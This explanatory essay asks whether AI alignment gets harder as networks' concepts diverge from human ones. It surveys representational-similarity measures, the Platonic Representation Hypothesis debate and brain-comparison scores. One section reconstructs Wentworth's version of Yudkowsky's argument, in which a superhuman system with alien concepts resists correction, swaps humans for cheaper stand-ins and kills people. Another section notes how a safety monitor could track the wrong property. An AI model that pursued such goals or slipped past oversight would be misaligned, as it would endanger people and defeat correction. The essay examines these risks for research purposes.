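# Does Alignment Get Harder as AI Cognition Diverges from Human Cognition?

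## What it would mean for an AI to think unlike people

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Alignment researchers can shape a network with examples and instructions, or try to interpret the numbers inside it, but they cannot simply look up how it reaches an answer. Both kinds of work should go better if the network uses roughly the same concepts as people. Researchers disagree about how far today's networks do that, whether more capable ones will, and how much it would matter if they stopped.

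### A child and a network sort photographs

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) compared how children, adults and various neural networks sort photographs into 16 categories, such as cats, dogs, elephants and trucks. The 146 children and adolescents, aged 4 to 15, saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet.

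A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the result on. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Training makes small changes to the weights, repeated over perhaps a million labelled photographs, until the right category usually gets the top score.

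The list of numbers that a layer produces for one photograph is the network's *representation* of that photograph. The child's representations are patterns of activity across neurons. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a practical test. A pattern counts as a representation if an observer can reliably read the information off it and changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

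A *concept* is a grouping or variable that a system uses to sort its inputs and guide its output. Suppose some combination of a network's units becomes active only for cats, and artificially activating it makes the network classify a truck as a cat. Then the network has something that functions as a concept of cat, though it may differ from the child's. A system's *ontology* is the whole set of concepts it uses to model the world, and an *alien concept* is one that the system uses but for which people have no ready counterpart.

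Three families of alignment method come up throughout the debate, and the photo sorter gives a small version of each.

- *Interpretability* is the study of what a network's internal parts represent and compute. Here it would mean finding the units that carry "cat". In a more capable system, a researcher might look for whatever represents "the user believes something false".
- *Value learning* means inferring what people want from their choices, judgments or words. Ask the sorter to set aside the pictures a family would want to keep, and give it a few hundred examples. Unless it has or can build a variable close to what the family meant, it will learn something else that happens to fit the examples.
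- *Oversight* means checking a system's reasoning and output, either directly or with tools people trust. A parent can leaf through the bins. With a language model, a supervisor can also read the chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer.

### Three kinds of likeness

For an AI, thinking like a person can mean giving the same answers, treating the same inputs as similar, or going through the same steps of computation.

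Whether an AI gives the same answers as people is the easiest kind of similarity to test. On undistorted photographs, adults and networks both score close to perfect. Huber and colleagues also used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Children and adults relied heavily on shape and tended to answer "cat", while the networks relied much more on texture. On distorted images, even 4- to 6-year-olds beat networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on far more data matched human accuracy on the distorted images, though apparently by using different strategies that need more data.

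A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, Ayzenberg and colleagues (2025) found that children as young as 3 could identify objects shown for 100 milliseconds. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, the only models that did better had more visual experience than a human could ever get.

To compare similarity among inputs, researchers compute how alike a system's representations are for every pair of photographs, then compare the resulting table of similarities with another system's. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes this as measuring whether two systems agree on which inputs are relatively similar and which are distinct. The comparison doesn't require matching individual units to individual neurons. Many papers call the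 result "representational alignment", which is not directly about making an AI do what people intend.

Performing the same computation is the strictest of these standards. It requires two systems to use the same intermediate variables and combine them in the same way, so that changing one of the variables has the same consequences in both. Systems that meet this standard also give the same answers. Apart from this link, two systems can easily meet one of the three standards without meeting another, as a simple arithmetic example shows.

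Suppose a layer has two units, one that separates animals from vehicles and one that separates cats from dogs. A cat photograph gives (3, 1), a dog (3, −1) and a truck (−3, 0). If we measure similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, cat and dog score 9 − 1 = 8 and cat and truck score −9, which looks sensible. We can then divide every first number by 3, multiply every second number by 3, and have the next layer undo both changes, so the network's answers stay exactly the same. But the cat is now (1, 3), the dog (1, −3) and the truck (−1, 0). Cat and dog now score −8 and cat and truck score −1, so by the same measure the cat is more similar to the truck than to the dog.

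Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the similarity table from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH, where each column of H is the representation of one input. They could even pick weights that arranged the items' representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a related effect, in which two networks respond to the same underlying properties but have very different tables because one holds more copies of some of those properties.

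Real networks probably have less freedom than this in how they represent a task. Braun and colleagues also showed that a network that has to keep working when its weights are noisy must use representations that reflect the task. Neither noisy inputs nor the need to do well on new examples imposed this limit.

A match between two similarity tables can also be misleading. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things nearly always have cat fur, so a child who groups by shape and a network that groups by texture may produce much the same table. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to measure similarity on varied inputs, including some in which such features don't occur together.

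Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and it reported both perfectly on new examples. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. In a similarity analysis, networks that reported both features looked very similar to networks that reported only the easy one. By the same measure, a photo sorter that also detects forgeries could look nearly the same as one that doesn't, and anyone relying on the analysis would miss the forgery detection.

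Two systems can even carry out the same steps using representations that look nothing alike. Homomorphic encryption, for example, is a way of computing on encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches the result of the corresponding step in the ordinary computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that this is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems end up with plainer formats. But it does prove that a computation can be orderly even if an observer can't read its representations.

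Differences between how an AI and a person think matter for alignment mostly on unfamiliar inputs. A child and a neural network that agree on ten thousand ordinary images of cats can disagree on the first image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, and no one could predict this from their earlier agreement.

### The argument in steps

The worry that alignment gets harder as AI thinking moves away from ours can be set out like this:

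1. To align a system, people must be able to find, name or point to the concepts that guide its behaviour.
2. The less those concepts resemble human ones, the harder that is.
3. As AI systems become more capable, their concepts become less like human ones.
4. So alignment methods weaken as capability grows.

Steps 1 and 2 together imply that *if* AI concepts diverge from ours, alignment gets harder. Step 3 is a claim about a trend, and either claim could be true without the other. For example, an alien concept of "cat" might be very hard to find, but networks might keep a concept that any child would recognise, however capable they become. Networks might also drift far from human concepts and stay manageable because they can translate on request. Motives are a separate question, since a system could share every human concept and still have different goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees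 with the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about motives.

Step 1 is a fairly strong claim. A parent can see that there is a truck in the cat bin without knowing how it got there, and some oversight likewise checks outputs without knowing how they were produced. The step is more plausible where nobody can check the output directly, or where the system will face situations that no test covered.

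Step 3 may hold for only some concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives several reasons to expect drift. There may be many workable ways to divide reality into concepts, with ours determined by human needs and brains. Other concepts may also be more useful for hard problems or closer to the truth. But the essay suggests that everyday perceptual concepts probably will not drift. Our concept of a dog is much the same as the ancient Greeks', even though we have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics. Alien concepts are more likely, according to the essay, in theoretical science and mathematics, and in specialised domains where a concept exists only to serve some activity, as "pawn" exists for chess.

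Unfortunately, the concepts that alignment most needs, such as harm or consent, don't sit comfortably with either the dogs or the physics.

### The strong form, as Wentworth reconstructs it

The most extreme version of the argument comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doesn't believe it. He works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads almost any capable learner to similar concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he tried to identify the one difference in belief that would explain why Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis. Yudkowsky had earlier written of AI that "it is utterly alien on a staggering scale".

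Wentworth then considers what would follow if people built superhuman systems that pursue goals, and human concepts could not be faithfully translated into those systems' ontology at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit. Giving such a system human values would be impossible, and so would getting it to follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the words mean. A system that cared about keeping "humans" around would care about its own version of the category, and might fill it with something that takes fewer resources and that no person would call human. Interpretability tools, however good, would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, would also fail unless the concept is so natural that even a very alien mind would have it.

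In Wentworth's story, AI systems' ontologies get stranger as the systems gain power, and people die once a system pushes the world past the point where the translation between its concepts and human ones holds. He would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world. But he calls the story oversimplified and considers it more realistic that a translation exists but is so long that instilling it takes very high precision. He puts about 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right about the concepts.

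Yudkowsky's reply under the post was milder than the reconstruction. He expected some overlap with human concepts on purely predictive matters, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts tied to action, and much less for "reflective" ones, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example was "easy to understand", which might have no equivalent in a system without anything like effort. He thought human values and corrigibility were heavily reflective. He also suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can robustly point an AI at *any* intended goal, even one that translates well into the AI's concepts.

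Other readers disputed the premise. One argued that a system with no access to human concepts couldn't read human science and would have to rebuild it from scratch, which would take a long time. Wentworth gives a relevant toy example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Because its simulation contains people, it could predict them well without ever using a concept like "person". It might give the same exam answers as a person without taking any of the same steps, by working out which marks on the page would lead the grader's body to award points.

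A commenter responded that such a system could surely work out what people mean by "company" or "accept" by predicting how they would answer questions, and so do the translating itself. Wentworth said that he was playing devil's advocate and that his own median view was the same. The objection seems right for questions people can answer, but it helps less where they would have no settled answer or where the system has no reason to consult the translation before acting.

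### What would count as evidence

Measuring the trend requires comparing systems of different capability on inputs where different ways of thinking produce different responses. It would be evidence of divergence if networks agreed with people less as they improved on images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, or if a growing share of internal variables demonstrably drove behaviour but had no name that an expert could give them. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which better object recognisers often matched human judgments less well, which is some evidence for the trend, though from a narrow task.

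If very different networks kept arriving at the same recognisable concepts as they improved, that would be evidence against the view that AI cognition is diverging from human cognition. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes training networks with different designs on different data from the physical world and looking for convergence in what they represent. Networks could converge on concepts that people don't share, so the comparison needs to include people. The convergence might also be limited to easy features that dominate similarity scores.

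Testing whether alignment gets harder as AI cognition diverges from human cognition requires holding capability fixed, because harder tasks are harder to supervise whatever concepts the system uses. Comparing an old model with a new one would not separate the two effects. A fairer test would take two equally accurate networks, one with concepts closer to human ones, plant the same fault in both, and see whether researchers find it less often in the less human-like network. The claim would gain support if they did, and lose some if they found the fault equally often or if a simple translation recovered the human concepts. Existing work hints that such a translation may be possible. In one study that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, most of the vision models had low similarity to people, but a learned linear transformation could shrink the gap. If the researchers' methods failed just as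 badly on the network with more human-like concepts, that would favour Yudkowsky's other suspicion, that the difficulty lies in directing a system at a goal at all.

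## Measuring whether two networks represent things alike

To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and record how a chosen layer in each network represents each input. They then use a similarity measure to reduce the two sets of representations to a single score, which means little without a baseline, the score two unrelated networks would get. The choice of inputs, layer, measure or baseline can change the result, and much of the dispute since 2024 over whether AI systems are coming to represent the world alike has been about these choices.

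To compare two networks, researchers first choose the inputs. Two vision models can take the same photographs, but a language model can't, so researchers give it the captions instead. The similarity score holds only for inputs like the ones they used. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text embedding models, which turn a piece of text into one list of numbers. The models' representations were more alike for frequent English words than for rare ones, so a test on everyday vocabulary would give a higher score than a test on unusual words.

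Researchers also have to choose where in a network to measure. A large network has dozens of layers, and they can pick one in advance or try them all. A language model also produces a separate list for every word or word fragment it reads, and researchers can average those lists or keep only the last one.

### Three measures on three objects

The units of two networks don't correspond one to one, so the three measures below compare how each network represents the inputs in relation to one another. Researchers comparing networks with brains often instead predict brain recordings from a weighted sum of a network's units.

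*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, takes a set of inputs, such as an apple, a pear and a hammer. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and then correlates the two sets of distances.

| Pair | Distance in system A | Distance in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and pear | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Apple and hammer | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pear and hammer | 0.8 | 0.9 |

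The average distance is about 0.63 in A and 0.67 in B. Subtracting each system's average from its distances, multiplying the matching remainders and adding the products gives 0.233. The largest total that remainders of this size could give is 0.243, so the correlation is 0.233 / 0.243, or about 0.96. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead. The apple and pear are the closest pair in both systems, but the fruit further from the hammer is different in each, so the rank correlation is only 0.5.

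RSA scores don't depend on which units carry the information or on the overall scale of the distances. In the rank version, they also don't depend on how much larger one distance is than another.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) works with similarities instead of distances. Write one network's representations as a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each unit's average. Do the same for the other network to get Y. Linear CKA is then

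‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as multiplying out the similarities of every pair of inputs in each network and asking how well the two tables line up. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the representations together, or scaling them all by the same amount, leaves it unchanged.

Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, even when the network's answers stay the same. The photo sorter's original layer represents the cat, dog and truck as (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0), and its rescaled version represents them as (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, 0). CKA between the two is only 0.23, and RSA on straight-line distances gives −1, the lowest possible score. So a low score is poor evidence that two networks behave differently.

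The third measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, compares which inputs lie closest to each other in each system. It lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both systems, calculates the share that the two lists have in common, and averages that share over all the inputs. With k = 1, the apple and the pear are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, but the hammer's nearest neighbour is the pear in A and the apple in B. Two of the three inputs match, so the score is 0.67. The measure ignores the distances themselves, the order within each list and any inputs that aren't on the lists.

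We can test how meaningful these scores are by shuffling the labels in system B, so that its apple might be compared with A's hammer. There are six ways to match three objects across the two systems, including the correct one.

| Measure | Score with the correct pairing | Average over all six pairings |
|---|---|---|
| RSA on distances | 0.96 | 0 |
| RSA on ranks | 0.5 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.56 |
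| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

(The CKA row treats the distances as straight-line distances between points.) RSA and CKA both give 0.96, but CKA would average 0.56 if the pairing were arbitrary. The RSA score is also less impressive than it looks, because two of the six possible pairings reach 0.96 or more. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of inputs, which makes such an accidental match much less likely, but a measure's chance score can still differ from zero.

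### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by proposing that networks trained in different ways, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. On this view, photographs and captions both reflect the same world, so networks that get good enough at predicting either would end up representing that world in similar ways.

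Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 other image-classification tasks each could handle. Models that could handle more tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another, while weaker models had more varied representations.

The second test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, by measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Each pair's score was the highest across all combinations of their layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also raised the score, which fits the idea that two models' representations can match only on information both models receive. For example, a caption can't fully convey what a total solar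 eclipse looks like, and a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph.

The highest cross-modal score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. This is still far above the score of about 0.01 that unrelated representations would average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real differences that still need explaining.

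"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. It then compared nearest neighbours instead, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That reason is sensible, but the measure limits what the result can show. Two models could agree about which animals resemble a cat and still differ widely on how animals relate to vehicles.

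### What unrelated networks score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's width and depth can both raise its similarity scores without any increase in real similarity.

CKA gives even unrelated networks a score above zero, and this chance score grows with width, the number of units in a layer. CKA depends on how closely each unit in one network rises and falls with each unit in the other. For unrelated units the true relation is zero, but a finite sample almost never gives exactly zero, and because CKA squares the result, positive and negative errors can't cancel. In the simplest case, where the units are independent and have a variance of 1, each squared error averages 1/(n − 1) over n inputs. If each network has d units, there are d² pairs, so the total averages d²/(n − 1). CKA divides this total by two terms that each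 grow only as √d, so the chance score grows roughly as d/n. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks score about 0.1. In the vision-language comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

Comparing nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of the n − 1 other inputs is equally likely to be on the second network's list, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

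Deeper networks can seem more alike by chance because researchers often report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above a typical one. Gröger and colleagues showed this effect by filling the layers of two imaginary networks with random numbers. The best CKA score was higher when each network had 128 layers than when each had two, although the networks had no real similarity in either case.

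Their correction breaks the pairing between inputs and then repeats the whole analysis. Keep the first network's representations in order and shuffle the second's, so that a picture of a bridge might now go with a caption about a frog. Use the same shuffle for every layer, compute the scores for all the layer pairs and take the highest, exactly as in the original analysis. After, say, 200 shuffles there are 200 scores that could only have come from chance. Add the real score to them and find the value that marks off the top 5%. If the real score s is no higher than this threshold τ, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise it is

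(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

so that perfect agreement still scores 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.20. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest wasn't enough in their simulations, because the search through the layers brought some of the inflation back.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the vision-language comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another all-distances measure, which rotates one set of points onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between video models and language models gave similar results, at least for the larger video models.

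A version of CKA that counts mainly close pairs showed no similarity after calibration, so even the distances between neighbours didn't match. The models grew more alike only in which items were neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*: networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two networks that matched in every distance would also have the same neighbours.

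A correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero, and they say they are reporting a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence, not a disproof of it. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that reasoning about random numbers carries over to real networks, whose representations are highly structured. They suggest that wider layers can keep different attributes of an object from interfering with each other, which would make real agreement rise with width. This seems a stronger objection to the explanation than to the correction, because shuffling leaves each network's real representations intact and only breaks the link between them.

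### Disputes about the correction

By the autumn of 2026 there were two substantial replies, and they partly disagree with each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and the nearest-neighbour measure differ in two ways. CKA covers all the inputs and takes distances into account, while the neighbour measure covers only nearby inputs and ignores how far away they are. If a trend disappears under CKA, either difference could be responsible.

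They therefore built a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. For each pair of networks, they then counted the links the two trees shared. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and more capable models generally scored higher. Across the pairs, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour scores.

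You et al. next required the lengths of the shared links to match too. At one setting, a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's contribution to roughly 0.4. The neighbour score then fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. Some fall was inevitable, since any mismatch now lowered the scores. More informatively, the scores also rose less steeply with capability as the requirement got stricter. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those things are.

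*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) appears to weaken the global half of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared, so the new measure mostly repeated the neighbour measure with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters and so reflect more of the global structure, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the match improves with model size.

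They also argued that the calibration can itself remove a trend in CKA. Layers have different chance scores because their activity effectively spreads over different numbers of directions. When researchers shuffle the inputs and keep the highest score, the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance scores, which aren't necessarily the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10. A larger model's best pair scores 0.40, but some other layer raises its threshold to 0.30. After calibration, the scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the larger model looks less similar.

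Something like this seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 (CKA always falls as size increases) to 1 (CKA always rises).

| Model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

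When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. Gröger and colleagues designed the calibration to limit false alarms, and it still does that, but the calibrated scores were never guaranteed to rank models correctly by similarity.

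The counter-evidence also has problems. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and three sizes fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would hold after calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed. Their work doesn't support the strong Platonic claim either. They tested whether CKA was low only because vision and language models put all the distances in the same order but stretch them differently, and allowing for such a stretch explained almost none of the remaining disagreement.

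The neighbour result is also less secure than it looks. Huh and colleagues clip the most extreme activity values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family, the neighbour trend went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00. This is one family at one depth, but the conclusion shouldn't depend on a processing step that few readers would notice.

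The score also depends on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger test sets, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, the median overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But ten neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 images and the closest 0.06% of 16,384, so the larger set is a much finer test. Chance overlap also fell, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from roughly twice chance to 14 times chance. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the scores stayed fairly stable for k = 10 and k = 100. Vision and language models seem to match on which items are broadly similar, but much less on which are most similar. Distinctions like the one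 between consent and reluctant agreement may depend on these finer similarities.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

All of these studies measure whether networks arrange their inputs alike, but none measures what the networks then do with those inputs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to find out by giving 16 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

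Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 main models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. This is the reverse of what we would expect if similarity came from understanding the problems correctly. Pairs of models also had more similar representations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). A possible reason is that the models spread their attention more evenly over the words on hard problems, which would reduce the differences between them, though the evidence for this is only a correlation.

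The pattern reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs separate testing.

They also divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would get the problem right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models representing the question similarly but reaching an answer in different ways. However, some of the drop may come from the format of the output, because the last layers prepare the next word fragment and these models divide text into different fragments.

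Their third test was for information that models share but don't use. A classifier trained to predict one model's correct answers from its representations reached 66% accuracy on other models. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a broader test. This is the weakest of the three results, because always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9% accuracy. The classifier had found very little, so removing those directions should be expected to have little effect.

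None of these CKA scores received the shuffling correction, and each difficulty group had only about 200 problems for representations thousands of numbers wide, which is when chance scores are the biggest concern. Untrained networks with random weights scored higher with one another (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612), which shows that much of the raw similarity doesn't come from learning. The absolute scores probably shouldn't be given much weight, but the comparison between hard and easy problems may still hold, because the groups were similar in size and a neighbour measure showed the same pattern.

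Even so, the general point doesn't depend on this experiment. Braun and colleagues had already proved that, in simple networks, the similarity of representations can be completely unrelated to the similarity of answers. Usama and Chang add some imperfect evidence that the two also diverge in language models of ordinary design.

### What a high score licenses

A high score, once corrected for chance, supports the claim that two layers group a certain kind of input in similar ways. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to category names without any paired examples. They looked for the pairing that best aligned the relations within a vision model with those within a language model. With ten categories they could check every possible pairing, and they reached up to 100% accuracy. A version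 that would work on larger problems sorted a standard set of photographs with 51.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Such shared structure could help people translate between systems whose units have nothing in common.

A high similarity score doesn't establish what the representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and also, in bad light, for horses. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show which is true, because that network could have the same ambiguity. Landau and Keren think what the state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it, which takes causal experiments to find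 out.

The same ambiguity could matter a great deal in a safety monitor. One state might track whether a statement is false, and another whether most people would call it false. On ordinary examples, the two would rarely differ, and any similarity measure would treat them as the same.

Agreement between networks also doesn't make them human-like. The networks that classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant could agree closely with one another and still all disagree with a four-year-old. Agreement also doesn't show that any capable mind would represent things the same way. Ramidi and Scharp note that all the data behind these networks come from human activity on Earth, so a structure the networks share might reflect the world in general, human beings, or conditions particular to Earth.

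The vision-language comparisons are also limited as evidence on whether AI cognition is drifting away from ours, because they rely mostly on language models from 2023 or earlier, such as BLOOMZ and the first LLaMA. Among those models, the more capable ones usually shared more neighbours with vision models, which is mild evidence against the idea that networks diverge from one another as they become more capable. The comparisons can't show whether the agreement kept rising, levelled off or reversed in the far stronger models of 2026.

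Interpretability researchers would like to apply what they learn about one network to others. If they had found the units that represent "the user believes something false" in one model, a high similarity score between that model and another would give them a reasonable place to start looking in the second. They would still have to change the units they found there and see whether the model's behaviour changed as expected.

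## Comparing networks with human and monkey brains

Researchers compare networks with recordings of brain activity to find out whether networks resemble people and not just one another. They show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or monkey, then test how well the network's activity matches or predicts the brain's. This measures *brain similarity*, which many papers call "brain alignment" or a "brain score". If brain similarity fell as networks became more capable, that would be evidence that AI cognition is moving away from ours. Researchers disagree about whether it falls in vision, while the bigger dispute in language is about what the scores measure.

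### From network units to brain responses

Some recordings come from electrodes in a monkey's brain, which pick up the activity of single neurons or small groups. Most of the human recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, and the signal lags several seconds behind their activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) pick up electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. They are much faster than fMRI but make it harder to tell where a signal came from.

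The most common measure of brain similarity is *linear predictivity*, which is how accurately a weighted sum of a network's units predicts brain responses to new inputs. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second for a cat photograph, 6 times for a dog and 2 times for a truck. The photo sorter's two units give (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0) for the same photographs. The first unit plus twice the second plus 5 equals the neuron's firing rate for all three photographs.

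The rescaled sorter, with (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, 0), does just as well if the weights are 3 and 2/3. RSA and CKA gave these two sorters very low similarity scores, but a linear map's weights can undo the rescaling.

A perfect fit to three photographs means nothing, though, because we could choose two weights and a constant to match any three responses, even random ones. The same problem arises with real networks, which have thousands of units, while researchers may have only a few hundred recorded responses. To deal with it, researchers penalise large weights and test the fit on inputs they didn't use to choose the weights.

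Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, give a clear version of the procedure. For each training input x, let z(x) be the activity of one network layer and y(x) the brain's response. They choose the weights W and constants b that minimise

Σ ‖y(x) − Wz(x) − b‖² + α‖W‖².

The first part is the prediction error. The second is the penalty, and they set its strength, α, by trying different values within the training data. They also use the training data to pick the layer that best predicts each brain region. Then they predict the responses to the test inputs, correlate these predictions with the recordings and average the correlations within each region.

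The last step is to divide the network's score by the *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by showing the same picture several times and checking how consistent the responses are. Suppose half the variance in a voxel's response to a single showing comes from the picture and half is noise. A model that captured the picture's effect exactly would reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging four showings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the ceiling to √(1/1.25), or about 0.89. A network that scores 0.45 on those averages has reached about half the ceiling.

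Some papers report correlations, and others report the share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation. A network whose correlation is half the ceiling therefore explains only a quarter of the explainable variation. Scores also depend on how much brain data was used to fit the map. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of recorded responses, and that this had a larger effect than any change they made to the networks. Comparing absolute scores from different datasets therefore makes little sense.

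### Vision networks and the end of easy gains

The modern version of this work began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects had units that responded much like neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system (recounted in Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). A network trained only to classify objects predicted these neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them.

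This raised the hope that simply building better AI would produce better models of the brain. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests networks on private data from neural and behavioural experiments. For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the brain better.

Linsley and colleagues argue that this relationship has now reversed, based on three benchmarks. The first is Brain-Score's own test on IT neurons. Linear predictivity rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained around half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond 70%, more accurate networks tended to predict the neurons less well.

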